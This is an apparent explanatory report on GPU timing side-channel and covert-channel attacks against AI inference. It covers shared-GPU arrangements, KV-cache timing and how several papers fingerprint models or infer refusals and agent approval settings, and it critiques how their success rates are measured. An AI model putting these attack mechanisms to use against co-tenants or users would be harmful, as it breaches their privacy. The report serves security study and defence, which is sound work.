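# GPU timing side-channel attacks on AI inference, and what their reported success rates establish

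## What is being timed, and who is in a position to time it?

A timing side-channel attack on AI inference measures how long operations take in order to learn about a running AI model or the people using it. Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. Much of that work happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. GPUs are expensive, so cloud companies often rent one server, and sometimes one GPU, to several customers at the same time. Researchers have reported success rates above 90% for several attacks that exploit this sharing. Nearly all of those figures come from laboratories, and it is an open question whether the attacks would succeed as often on a busy commercial service.

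### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as elapsed time, from which an observer infers something secret. Suppose two flats share a narrow water pipe, so the downstairs kettle fills more slowly whenever the upstairs tenant showers. By timing only their own kettle for a month, the downstairs tenant can learn when the upstairs tenant gets up and which weekends they spend away. In a covert channel, two cooperating parties use the same kind of signal deliberately to communicate. The tenants would have one if they agreed that a running shower means 1 and a dry one means 0.

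Programs running on the same computer often share hardware, and one can slow another down by using it. A cache, a small fast store for recently used data, has limited room, so one program's data can push out another's, and the second program must then read its data from slower memory. When two programs send requests to the same memory controller, some of the requests have to wait. The slowed program can detect these delays by timing its own work, without any access to the other program's data.

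Gu, Levine and colleagues built both kinds of channel from one signal in *Behind Bars*. In their covert channel, the sender launches work on its part of a GPU to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0, while the receiver times its own memory reads, which slow down slightly when the sender is busy. They then removed the sender and applied the same receiver to a language model, which constantly launches work as it answers. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) also demonstrated both kinds in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. Two colluding programs exchanged 20 bits per second, and a separate experiment estimated the length of a model's answers without a colluding sender.

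A covert channel is easier to demonstrate than a side channel because the sender can make the signal as strong as the hardware allows and agree on timing with the receiver in advance. A working covert channel proves that activity on one side of a boundary is detectable on the other. Separate evidence is needed to show whether a victim who is not trying to communicate leaks anything valuable.

### Inside a GPU server

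A GPU calculates in its compute units. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU released in 2022, has 132 of them. Each compute unit has a private first-level cache, and all of them share a larger second-level cache, which is 50 megabytes on the H100 that Gu and colleagues tested. The GPU also has its own memory, 80 gigabytes on that card, which takes much longer to reach than the caches.

Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the hardware translates into physical locations using page tables. Because this lookup is slow, a GPU keeps recent results in address-translation caches, which have limited space. In Jin, Guo and Zhang's attack on virtualised GPUs, the attacker fills the translation cache with its own entries, lets the victim run, and then uses timing to find out which entries have gone.

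A GPU starts work when a program on the server's ordinary processor, the CPU, launches a kernel, which is a function that runs on the GPU. Kernels are short and numerous. Gu and colleagues counted about 19,000 launches in a single run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model.

Data moves between the GPU and the server's main memory, called host memory, over a link named PCIe. When a GPU reads host memory directly, another translation unit, the IOMMU, converts the address using page tables that are also in host memory. Requests from two GPUs with separate compute units, caches and memory can therefore still queue at the same host memory controller, and Song and colleagues exploit this path. Large servers also have direct links between GPUs, NVIDIA's NVLink and NVSwitch. Traffic on those links varies with the application and may also vary with the data it processes. *NVBleed* (2025), a study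 of attacks on these links, starts from that variation.

Operators who want several customers on one GPU have three main arrangements to choose from.

Time slicing lets programs take turns on a whole GPU, each for a few milliseconds. The GPU gives all processes an equal share of time, according to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, but provides no memory or fault isolation between them.

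NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own compute units, cache slices and memory. NVIDIA describes the instances' paths through the memory system as separate and isolated, but Gu and colleagues have found signals that cross from one instance to another, as have Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) in *PAGE404*.

vGPU is NVIDIA's technology for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines, with a fixed portion of GPU memory reserved for each. The virtual machines either receive a MIG instance each or take turns, and the default scheduling rates in NVIDIA's *vGPU Features*, 480 or 960 per second depending on how many are sharing, imply turns of roughly two milliseconds or one.

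The sharing arrangement determines what a co-tenant, another customer or user whose program runs on the same physical machine as the victim's, can observe. Under time slicing, attacker and victim never compute at the same time. The attacker can inspect what the victim's turn did to a cache or time the turn itself. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues timed the turn with a program that only counts through an empty loop. When another program's turn interrupts the loop, the loop takes longer to finish, and the extra time is the length of that turn. Under MIG, the two programs run in parallel, so the attacker can watch continuously, but they no longer share a cache.

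### What happens while a model answers

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in one pass and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the rest one token at a time. During both stages, the server stores intermediate results, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for text it has already processed.

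Prefill keeps the compute units busy, while decode does little calculation per step but reads back the entire KV cache each time, and the cache grows with the answer. With a prompt of *S* tokens and an answer of *T* tokens, step *t* reads about *S* + *t* stored entries, for a total of about *TS* + *T*²/2 over the whole answer. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of KV cache management, gives the same growth rate. Long answers to long prompts therefore generate heavy memory traffic, which another workload sharing the hardware can detect.

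Decoding a single request leaves much of a GPU unused, so servers process many requests together as a batch. *TaxBreak* (2026), a study of inference overheads, attributes this reliance on batching to how little of a single request's decode can run in parallel. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) describes a common scheme in which the server batches decode steps from many requests and runs each prefill on its own. Batching hinders an attacker on the hardware because, when a kernel serves thirty users at once, the attacker cannot tell which of them caused a change in its timing. Gu and colleagues avoid this problem in their language-model attacks by assuming that the victim uses a fixed batch size, such as one. They argue that people rent a MIG instance mostly for personal use.

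### Which facts show up in the timing

The number, type and size of a model's layers determine which GPU kernels run, in what order and for how long, so models with different architectures produce different patterns of kernel launches. An attacker records this pattern as a trace, a series of timing measurements taken while the victim runs. In the traces that Gu and colleagues collected, prefill and decode are easy to tell apart by eye, because prefill kernels run longer and their launches are further apart.

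Longer prompts take longer to process during prefill, and each additional output token requires another decode step. If a model refuses requests in one sentence and grants them in several paragraphs, an observer can use the duration of an answer to guess whether the model refused. Song and colleagues built an attack on this difference, but it fails on models that refuse at length.

Cache hits have the largest effect that an ordinary customer can see. Many servers keep the KV cache of earlier requests and reuse it when a new prompt begins with the same text. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *PrefixBench-H100*, measured the saving on one H100 with a 7.6-billion-parameter model and vLLM, a widely used serving program. Sending requests one at a time, they recorded the median time to first token:

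| Shared opening text | Server computes it afresh | Server reuses it from the KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 ms | 25 ms |
| 2,048 tokens | 92 ms | 37 ms |
| 8,192 tokens | 345 ms | 53 ms |

The middle column shows that response time reveals prompt length, and the difference between the last two columns reveals whether the server had seen the text before. At 8,192 tokens that difference is almost 300 milliseconds, whereas an attacker on the hardware may have to work with differences of nanoseconds.

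Other users' traffic can hide this timing difference, though. When Shewale and colleagues kept cache reuse on, fixed the prompt's opening at 4,096 tokens and sent requests in bursts, the median time to first token rose from 42 milliseconds for a lone request to 759 with 32 in flight. The share of input that the server took from its cache stayed at about 85%. Waiting in the queue accounted for an average of 154 milliseconds of the time. A single slow response might therefore result from a cache miss or from heavy traffic.

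The values of a model's weights, which are set in training and hold most of what the model has learned, usually do not affect how long inference takes. An ordinary matrix multiplication performs the same operations whatever those values are. Consistent with this, *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) noted that earlier side-channel attacks on GPUs had recovered the architecture of neural networks but never the parameters.

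Designers sometimes make the amount of work depend on the data. Some networks save time by skipping multiplications by zero, and *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes a timing attack that predicts such a network's classifications from the time saved. Power management can also create timing channels, including in AI accelerators built into CPUs. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) showed this for Intel's AMX matrix unit, which powers down when idle and takes measurably longer on its next use. It also cites Thor, an earlier attack in which the time AMX takes in its lowest power state depends on the operands and reveals how many are zero, which is far less information than the full matrix.

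### Five observer positions

What an observer can time depends on where the observer sits.

| Observer | What it shares with the victim | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Another program on the same GPU | The whole GPU, in turns | The length of the victim's turns (Kim and colleagues); which of its own cached address translations have disappeared (Jin and colleagues) |
| A program in another partition of that GPU | The physical chip and, where customers run in containers, the driver | Small delays in its own memory reads when the victim launches kernels (Gu and colleagues); delays in moving its own data into GPU memory (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) |
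| A program on another GPU in the same server | Host memory and its controller; sometimes the links between GPUs | The time its own reads of host memory take (Song and colleagues); delays on the links (*NVBleed*) |
| A remote customer, or an eavesdropper on the network | The customer shares the service's queue, batches and perhaps KV cache; the eavesdropper shares only the network path | The customer: time to first token and time between tokens for its own requests. The eavesdropper: when the encrypted packets of someone else's answer arrive, and how large they are |
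| The machine's operator | Everything | All of the above, plus hardware counters and profilers that report activity directly |

The first three positions require no special privileges. The attacker that Song and colleagues describe can allocate its own memory, run ordinary GPU code and read a clock, but has no administrator rights, no access to hardware counters and no account with the service it spies on. It does need to share a machine with its target, and cloud customers do not normally choose who else is on their machine. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite earlier research on techniques for getting onto the same machine as a chosen target, but their own experiments, like the others in these rows, begin with attacker and victim already in place.

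A remote customer needs only an account to send requests and time the responses. These timings are much coarser, because they include delays from the network, the queue and whatever else the server is doing. They also cover only the customer's own requests, so the customer can learn about another user only through something the two share.

The operator can measure the most but usually has the least reason to use timing, because whoever runs a machine can usually read the model and the prompts directly from its memory. Profilers count kernels and cache requests exactly, so Gu and colleagues used one to discover their signal before looking for a version that an unprivileged attacker could time. Profilers typically require privileged access, and security-sensitive installations disable them. An operator has reason to use timing only under confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data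 and code in use encrypted or isolated from the operator. The operator's control over the rest of the system is then an advantage. Kalyanapu and colleagues mention Microscope, a technique that changes how the operating system handles memory faults so that a short stretch of protected code runs repeatedly, until a timing difference too faint to detect in one run becomes obvious.

### Attacks that do something else

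Press reports often group timing attacks with several other kinds of attack on GPUs, although the defences against them differ.

GPUBreach, from a University of Toronto team, is a Rowhammer attack, which reads a row of memory cells so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighboring rows. The Hacker News reports that GPUBreach flips bits in the GPU's page tables to let an unprivileged program read and write any GPU memory, then uses bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take over the whole server. Two other attacks from the same period, GDDRHammer and GeForge, corrupt page tables in a similar way. A timing attacker, by contrast, neither reads nor changes the victim's memory. Error-correcting memory, which the report mentions as a stopgap against Rowhammer, repairs flipped bits, so it doesn't protect against timing attacks.

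ModelSpy reconstructs a model's layer structure from the faint electromagnetic emissions of the GPU running it. Researchers led by Han Jun of KAIST, a South Korean university, picked up these emissions with an antenna small enough for a backpack. They tested the method on five consumer graphics cards. Popular Science gives a range of about six metres and reports that it worked through glass, wood and concrete. The result resembles that of a timing attack, since ModelSpy recovers the architecture but cannot recover the weights, but the attacker has to bring an antenna within range of the GPU.

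BarraCUDA requires even closer physical access but recovers more information. Horvath and colleagues opened NVIDIA Jetson devices, small computers for products such as cameras and robots, and placed an electromagnetic probe where the chip leaked most. Emissions vary with the numbers being multiplied even when the timing does not, so the researchers could use them to recover the actual weights. On the older of two devices, collecting the traces took ten days and extraction then took about six minutes per weight, though an attacker could process many weights in parallel.

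Leftover-data leaks occur when a GPU or its driver fails to clear memory or registers between one program and the next. The second program may then read what the first left there, without inferring anything from physical signals. These leaks are easy to confuse with timing leaks because both can happen when a shared GPU switches programs. Mohammadi and colleagues group residual register contents and timing effects together as "context switch leakage". Clearing the registers removes the leftover data, but the next program can still measure how long the switch took.

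## How is an attack demonstrated in the laboratory, and what do its scores measure?

Most success rates for timing attacks on AI come from experiments in which researchers run a victim program and an attacking program on a machine they control. They then check whether the attacker's timings identify what the victim was doing. The researchers need to know the right answers to score the attack, and they often give the attacker more knowledge than an outsider would have.

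### The standard experiment

Gu and colleagues followed the usual steps to test whether one customer can tell which language model another is running. They began with 20 candidate models from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. The victim always ran one of the 20, which makes this a closed-world test, meaning that the classifier, the program that identifies the model, has learned to recognise every workload the victim might run. A real victim might run a different model, and the classifier would then wrongly name one of the 20.

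An open-world test includes websites or other targets that were absent from the classifier's training data. *There's Always a Bigger Fish* (Cook, Drean and colleagues, 2022) used one to study website fingerprinting, which means identifying the site someone is visiting. The classifier had to name any of 100 "sensitive" websites and answer "non-sensitive" for 5,000 others. Each of the 5,000 appeared only once, so none of the non-sensitive sites in the test had been used in training.

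After choosing the candidates, researchers begin the profiling phase, in which they record labelled traces of each one. Gu and colleagues recorded 300 traces per model and varied the prompts, because longer answers change the trace. They made all the recordings on one server with one H100, so the attacker's examples matched the victim's GPU and driver exactly. An outsider would have to discover or guess that configuration. Mohammadi and colleagues list compiler optimisations, number formats and hardware scheduling among the factors that make traces harder to predict.

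Some experiments give the attacker many more advantages. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to infer whether an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, had been instructed to ask permission before consequential actions or to go ahead. They state that their attacker knows the model, both candidate instructions, the exact task, the order of the requests and which requests belong together. The agent handled one request at a time, and no third customer shared its part of the GPU. An outsider could plausibly know the candidate instructions, since agent frameworks document their approval settings. It is much harder to see how an outsider could know the exact task in advance and do trial runs of it under both instructions on the victim's own GPU.

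The researchers then train the classifier on the labelled traces. Gu and colleagues used a small neural network. Fu and colleagues needed only a simple rule in their first experiments. They measured how long a request kept the GPU busy and chose the setting whose average time for that task was closer to the measurement.

The classifier must then identify traces it has not seen. Gu and colleagues tested this with five-fold cross-validation. They divided their existing traces into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated the process until every part had served as the test. This makes good use of the data, but it doesn't require researchers to collect new traces on another day to check whether the old profile still works.

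Kim and colleagues recorded separate test traces for their attack on 20 image-recognition models, which they observed during training, so they could check how much a mismatch between profiling and attack would weaken it. Changing the images that the victim trained on lowered the average F1 score (defined below) only from 94.80% to 94.00%. Background activity had a much larger effect. With other programs running on the GPU, the average was 85.87% if their number was the same in both phases and 67.67% if it differed. The worst combination scored 50.16%. An attacker in the cloud doesn't control how many other programs are running, although Kim and colleagues point out that standard monitoring tools can be used to estimate the number.

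Laboratory experiments can also remove the need to find the victim's activity in a recording. Gu and colleagues recorded traces of three seconds each, long enough for any of the 20 models to finish one inference pass. An attacker watching a live machine would have to find the passes in a continuous recording. Fu and colleagues' attacker did detect the start and end of each request from its own timings, but in their first experiment it accepted a recording only if it found exactly 96 requests, the number it knew to expect.

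### What each score measures

Papers report results in different units, and a score means little without knowing what guessing would achieve. In a hypothetical test, a model refuses 20 of 100 requests, and an attacker tries to identify which ones. The attacker flags 25 requests as refused and is right about 15.

| Score | What it measures | In the example | What guessing achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
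| Accuracy | Share of all guesses that are right | 85% | 1 in *N* for *N* equally common candidates; 80% here, by never flagging anything |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 60% | The share of real refusals in the test: 20% |
| Recall | Share of real refusals that the attacker finds | 75% | The share of requests flagged: 25% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) | 67% | 22%, by flagging 25 requests at random |
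| Balanced accuracy | Average of the shares found in each class (75% of refusals, 87.5% of answers) | 81% | 50% for two classes, 1 in *N* for *N* |
| AUC | Probability that the classifier ranks a random refusal above a random answer | Depends on the full ranking | 0.5 |
| Spearman rank correlation | How well the order of the estimates matches the true order, from −1 to 1 | Suits quantities, such as answer length | 0 |

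Accuracy can make an attack look better than it is when one answer is usually correct. Song and colleagues tried to detect whether a language model was busy, and it was busy in 76.3% of the half-second intervals they tested. A program that always answered "busy" would therefore have been right 76.3% of the time. For this reason, they relied on AUC and balanced accuracy, on which such a program scores no better than random guessing.

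A modest score can still mean a large leak when there are many candidates. If 20 candidates are equally common, blind guessing is right 5% of the time, so an attack that is right half the time does ten times better than chance. Kim and colleagues' attack did roughly this well in its worst case. Cook and colleagues' attack identified the right website 49.8% of the time in Tor Browser, which gives web pages only a very coarse clock. Guessing among the 100 candidate sites would be right 1% of the time. The right site was among the attack's five best guesses 86.4% of the time, which might be enough for an attacker who can check a shortlist by other means.

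Cook and colleagues' results on Chrome show that comparing accuracies from different tests can be misleading. Their attack scored 96.6% in the closed world and 97.2% in the open world, although the open-world test was more demanding. A third of the open-world traces were non-sensitive, so a classifier that always answered "non-sensitive" would have scored 33%.

AUC summarises how well a classifier ranks cases, without fixing a threshold for saying yes. An AUC below 0.5 means that the signal runs in the opposite direction to the one expected. One of Song and colleagues' comparisons gave 0.29, which an attacker could turn into 0.71 by reversing the ranking. But a researcher who always reports the better of the two directions can never score below 0.5, so even pure noise will tend to look slightly informative. Song and colleagues had not replicated the 0.29 result and did not build on it.

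Rank correlation ignores the size of errors. An attacker who estimates every answer to be twice its true length gets a perfect score of 1, because the estimates are in the right order. A reader also needs the error in tokens to know how far off the estimates are.

All of these figures are less reliable when the test is small. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, the attack was right in 47 of 48 decisions, or 97.92%, and two more mistakes would have lowered its accuracy to 93.75%.

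### Measuring a covert channel

For a covert channel, researchers measure how fast two cooperating programs can communicate. They count the bits sent per second and the share that arrive wrong, then combine the two into a capacity, the rate at which usable information gets through. Gu and colleagues use the standard formula:

capacity = raw rate × (1 − *H*(*e*))

Here *e* is the bit error rate and *H* is the binary entropy function, which gives the fraction of each bit lost to uncertainty:

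*H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

With no errors, *H* is 0 and no capacity is lost. At a 50% error rate, *H* is 1 and the capacity is zero, because the received bits are no better than random guesses. Between these rates, the fraction of capacity lost is larger than the error rate, because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong. For example, if a channel sends 2,000 bits per second and 5% arrive wrong, *H*(0.05) is about 0.286 and the capacity is 2,000 × 0.714, or about 1,430 bits per second.

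Sending faster usually causes more errors, but it can still deliver more usable data. In replications of their covert channel, Song and colleagues found error rates of 1% to 2% at 20 bits per second and about 9% at 100. By the formula, the slower speed carries about 18 usable bits per second and the faster one about 56, if the programs use a good error-correcting code. Gu and colleagues tried a range of speeds on their own channel and found a peak capacity of 1.57 kilobits per second.

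Song and colleagues' receiver needed a strong signal, an agreed timetable, and a short sequence of known bits for calibration. Before calibration, it misread about 48% of the bits in the first transmission, which is no better than chance.

A victim doing its own work offers none of this help. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which any sender could get information through it, so a victim cannot leak faster than the best cooperating sender. The published figures are estimates of this limit, because they are for particular protocols and a better protocol might raise them.

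A channel that can carry data quickly for a cooperating sender may still reveal little about a victim. Identifying one model among 20 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. At 1.57 kilobits per second, a cooperating sender could transmit about 4,700 bits during one of Gu and colleagues' three-second traces, but a victim's activity may not reveal even the 4.3 bits needed to identify its model. A slow channel can still be harmful if the secret is small, such as whether a model refused a request.

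### How a test can flatter the attacker

Inflated scores are common in security research that uses machine learning. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) described ten common pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three. In 73% of the papers, the classifier benefited at least partly from information that would not be available in practice, and more than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without discussing their practical limits. The 30 were prominent papers rather than a random sample. They covered topics such as malware and network intrusion, not attacks on AI inference, but four concerned website fingerprinting, which uses the same experimental design as those attacks.

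Dividing the traces at random into training and test sets can inflate a score. A machine's timings drift over minutes as its temperature and background activity change, and two traces recorded close together share that drift. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the classifier has an easier task than it would with traces recorded a week later. Song and colleagues measured the effect on their busy-or-idle detector, which scored 0.956 when training and test data were interleaved in time. When they set its threshold on the first ten requests and tested it on the last ten, its balanced accuracy was 0.885.

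The effect can be much bigger. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) found that, when a data set of attacks on electricity grids was split randomly, 45.8% of the test rows had a near-copy in the training set, almost always from a few positions away in the same file. When whole files were held out and the training data was capped at 2,000 rows, a tuned conventional classifier scored only 0.032 above random guessing. On simulated grids, whose rows had no such near-copies, holding out whole days barely lowered the score. A random split doesn't necessarily make a result unreliable, but readers need to know how similar neighbouring recordings are.

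*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends splitting related data by user, device or scenario, and training on earlier data and testing on later data where time matters. Kim and colleagues partly followed this advice in their website experiment. They spread each site's recordings over about four days, which makes near-copies less likely, but then shuffled them before splitting them into training and test sets. The classifier could therefore learn from recordings made both before and after the ones it had to identify.

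Using one machine throughout also leaves untested whether a profile recorded on one GPU would work on another, which matters to an attacker who can't rehearse on the victim's machine. Kim and colleagues tested three types of GPU but adjusted the attacking program for each, so their results show that an attacker can rebuild the attack on a different card, not that a recorded profile would work there. Fu and colleagues restarted the victim and reloaded its model between profiling and attack, which is a stricter test than continuing the same session, but in their first experiment both phases used the same physical GPU.

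Researchers can also overestimate an attack's success when they choose its threshold. Many attacks depend on one, such as the duration above which the attacker decides that a model answered instead of refusing. If the researchers try several thresholds on the test traces and report the best result, part of the score is luck that won't recur on new traces. The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on separate validation data.

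Fu and colleagues took stronger precautions in their largest study. Before collecting any data, they fixed the classifier, the main measurement and the pass mark, and recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of these choices so that nobody could change them without detection. They also committed to the attack's guesses before looking at the true answers. The attack's balanced accuracy was 94.17%. They did not count an earlier experiment as blinded because someone could have reconstructed its answers from a number stored with the code, even though the classifier never read that number.

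Finally, a paper can leave out the runs that failed. Song and colleagues' attack on answer length reached a rank correlation of 0.99, but only when the attacker could tell where one request ended and the next began. Across three larger models, the attacker could do this in six of nine runs, and the paper reports both figures. An attack that is right 95% of the time on two thirds of its runs, and produces nothing on the rest, would be right only 63% of the time overall. Fu and colleagues account for this in their score by counting a missing guess as an error.

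### Whether the named cause is the real one

Even a score from a fair test may not measure what the researchers think it does. Arp and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier that detects malicious Android apps. In their first data set, the harmless apps came from Google's app store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, and one of the classifier's best clues that an app was harmless was the address of Google's store. When they took all the apps from Google's store, the share of malicious apps that the classifier found fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, but its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

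Misidentifying the source of a side-channel signal can lead defenders to protect the wrong hardware. Cook and colleagues re-examined a website-fingerprinting attack that researchers had attributed to the CPU's cache. The attacking program repeatedly read through a block of memory as large as the cache and counted how many times it finished in each short interval. The cache explanation was plausible because loading a website pushes some of that data out of the cache. When Cook and colleagues removed the memory reads and kept only the counting, the program identified 95.7% of visits, compared with 78.4% for the original on the same machine.

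Something other than the cache clearly revealed information, but the original attack might still have depended on the cache. Cook and colleagues tested this by disturbing each suspected signal in turn. Constantly overwriting the cache lowered the original attack's accuracy only from 78.4% to 76.2%. Triggering random interrupts, which make a CPU core pause its current program to handle a device or a system task, lowered it to 55.3%. The two kinds of noise cannot be matched on a common scale, so this comparison alone could not establish whether the attack depended on the cache.

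Cook and colleagues therefore removed possible causes from the stripped-down attack one at a time. Fixing the processor's clock speed and giving attacker and victim separate cores reduced accuracy only from 95.2% to 94.0%. Moving device interrupts away from the attacker's core brought it down to 88.2%. Some types of interrupt cannot be moved, and the attack still worked using those. They also logged interrupts inside the operating system and found that these accounted for more than 99% of the attacking program's pauses longer than 100 nanoseconds. Dividing up the cache, a common defence against cache attacks, would not have removed this signal.

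Kim and colleagues designed their GPU attack with a similar ambiguity in mind. Their empty loop uses almost no memory, so competition for a cache is unlikely to explain its delays.

If researchers can disable a suspected component, they can check whether the signal disappears, then re-enable the component and check whether the signal returns, as Song and colleagues did with the IOMMU. A signal that had only faded over time would not return. However, disabling one component may change the behaviour of others, which weakens the test.

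A control can also place the attacker where the proposed mechanism could not affect it. Fu and colleagues ran an identical timing program on the server's other GPU during the attack. It detected no activity from the victim. Even when the researchers gave it the true start times, it got only 21 of 48 decisions right, about what guessing would achieve. If it had done well, its success would have had to come from something the two GPUs shared or from the order of the requests.

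Another common check is to scramble the labels before training. In a related experiment, Fu and colleagues replayed a model's recorded activity on separate hardware, where the attack had a balanced accuracy of 81.11%. With scrambled training labels, it averaged 50.82%. A result well above chance would have pointed to a fault in the scoring. But the check can't identify which mechanism produced the original score, because scrambling breaks accidental links between trace and label as well as real ones. For example, if all traces of one setting were recorded in the morning and all traces of the other in the afternoon, a classifier that had learned only the time of day would still pass. Fu and colleagues guarded against this by running the two settings in shuffled order.

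## What can a program sharing the same GPU learn?

In laboratory tests, a program that took turns on a GPU with an AI model being trained could identify which of 20 known models it was. Researchers have used related methods to identify the website someone was opening, the 3D character an artist was rendering and the letters a person was typing on an on-screen keyboard. Few of these experiments targeted an AI service answering requests, so they show more about what GPUs leak than about what such a service would leak.

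### Contention and scheduling

In a contention attack, the attacker's accesses to a cache, translation cache or memory bank slow down when the victim uses the same one. In a scheduling attack, the attacker measures how long it waits for its next turn on the GPU, which shows how long the victim's turn lasted.

How long a contention effect lasts determines which kinds of GPU sharing let an attacker use it. A queue for a memory bank clears almost at once, so an attacker can detect it only while running at the same time as the victim. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) makes this possible by merging several programs into one workload that the GPU runs together. Changes to the cache last longer, so cache attacks also work under time slicing, where programs take turns. If the victim has pushed some of the attacker's data out of the cache, that data is still missing when the attacker's next turn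 begins. Scheduling attacks need time slicing, because programs that run together don't wait for turns.

### Early attacks read counters, not clocks

In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) described what they believed were the first general side-channel attacks between programs on a GPU. One victim was a benchmark program for back-propagation, which calculates how to adjust a neural network's weights during training. They varied the network's input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons, and the attacker tried to infer its size. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 86.6%, with only ten recordings for each size.

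The attacking program was designed to compete with the victim for caches, memory and arithmetic units. It measured the effect using the GPU's performance counters, which tally events such as cache misses, rather than by timing. Ordinary users could read these counters at the time, and NVIDIA responded by restricting access to privileged users.

According to Kim and colleagues, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2020) got round that restriction in *Leaky DNN* by installing an older graphics driver in the attacker's virtual machine. They then used the counters to infer design settings of three neural networks while the networks were being trained in another virtual machine on the same GPU. Both of these early attacks depended on an interface that NVIDIA could close, at least in principle. Later attackers looked for signals that any ordinary program can observe.

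### Identifying a model from the length of its turns

Kim and colleagues found such a signal in the GPU's scheduler. NVIDIA does not fully document how long a program's turn lasts, so they first measured it. They timed their empty loop alone and then beside a program that repeatedly multiplied matrices, lengthening the loop slightly each time. When the loop took less than about two milliseconds, it took the same time in both conditions. Just beyond that point, it took roughly two milliseconds longer beside the other program, because it had to stop and wait for a second turn. The delay increased again at regular intervals as the loop grew.

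They concluded that a turn can last at most about two milliseconds on all three consumer cards they tested, the RTX 2080 Ti, RTX 3080 and RTX 4090, released between 2018 and 2022. A program with less work to do gives up the GPU sooner. An attacker who makes the loop just long enough to need a second turn can record how long the victim used the GPU between the two turns. Repeating this thousands of times produces a trace of the victim's activity.

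The 20 candidate models came from three families of image-recognition network: eight from VGG, eight from ResNet and its variants, and four from ShuffleNet. Many were closely related. VGG-13, for example, has just two more layers than VGG-11, but the repeating pattern in its trace was visibly longer. The victim trained its model on 4,000 images, and each trace covered one complete pass through them. The F1 score averaged 94.40% across the three cards, compared with about 5% for random guessing, and was at least 93.5% on every card.

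In all of these tests, the victim was training a model, not serving one. Training repeats nearly the same operations on each batch of images, and Kim and colleagues point out that this repetition gives an attacker many chances to identify the model. A service that answers requests receives prompts of different lengths at irregular times and combines them into changing batches. The same scheduling signal might still reveal something about such a service, but the 94.40% score does not measure how often it would.

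The attacker learned only which of 20 published model designs the victim had picked, and none of the weights that training produces.

### How background work affects the score

Other programs on the GPU also take turns, so their activity gets mixed into the trace. The table lists the F1 scores that Kim and colleagues recorded with one, two or three extra programs on the RTX 4090.

| Extra programs during profiling | One during the attack | Two during the attack | Three during the attack |
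|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86.99% | 75.39% | 50.16% |
| Two | 69.47% | 82.82% | 70.84% |
| Three | 61.88% | 78.28% | 87.82% |

The attack scored 95.75% on the same card and images with no extra programs running. One extra program lowered the score by almost nine percentage points, even when the attacker had profiled under the same load. When the profiling load differed from the load during the attack, the average score fell to about 68%, still far above chance.

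Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could estimate the background load with a monitoring tool and adapt to it, but they do not report testing this. It would work only if the tool shows other customers' activity, which depends on how the operator has set up the sharing. Even a perfect estimate would only bring the score back to the matched level of about 86%.

The test also made the attack easier because every extra program was a copy of the same benchmark, which solves a system of equations. On a real shared GPU, the other programs would differ from one another, and their demands on the GPU would rise and fall during the attack.

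Browsers use the GPU to draw pages, so the same technique could identify which of 200 websites Chrome was displaying, and it was correct 92.11% of the time. This attack, too, requires the attacker to install an ordinary program on the machine. A malicious web page would probably not be enough, because a browser's compiler is likely to delete a loop that does nothing, and browsers do not offer a suitable clock.

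### When both programs run at once

When Kim and colleagues turned on MPS, their loop no longer had to wait for the matrix-multiplication program, so it could not measure that program's turns. Graphics programs cannot join MPS and still took turns with the loop, so the website attack still worked, at 93.56%. MPS would therefore hide a training run from this attack, but it also lets the attacker and victim run on the GPU at the same time, where they compete for memory.

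*Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) exploited that competition through a defense against Rowhammer. Newer memory chips count how often programs open rows of cells in each part of a memory bank. When the count gets high, the chip refreshes the rows at risk. If the count keeps rising, the chip blocks that part of the bank until a refresh has lowered the count. Two programs with data in the same part of a bank share the counter, so heavy use by the victim can make the attacker's next read several times slower.

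The researchers could no longer detect a block three microseconds after it began, so the signal lasts far too briefly to survive a change of turn. The attack on desktop graphics cards therefore assumes MPS. According to *Invalidate+Compare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024), MPS is off by default and users typically leave it off.

The refresh feature makes a very fast covert channel. On an RTX 3080, two cooperating programs sent 50.8 kilobytes per second through a single bank, with 0.03% of the bits wrong. On three other cards, they sent between 44.1 and 55.0 kilobytes per second, with error rates of 0.68% to 0.98%. The RTX 3080 rate, about 406 kilobits per second, is roughly 260 times the peak capacity that Gu and colleagues measured between MIG instances. However, the sender achieved this rate by repeatedly reading four chosen rows, which ordinary programs don't do on purpose.

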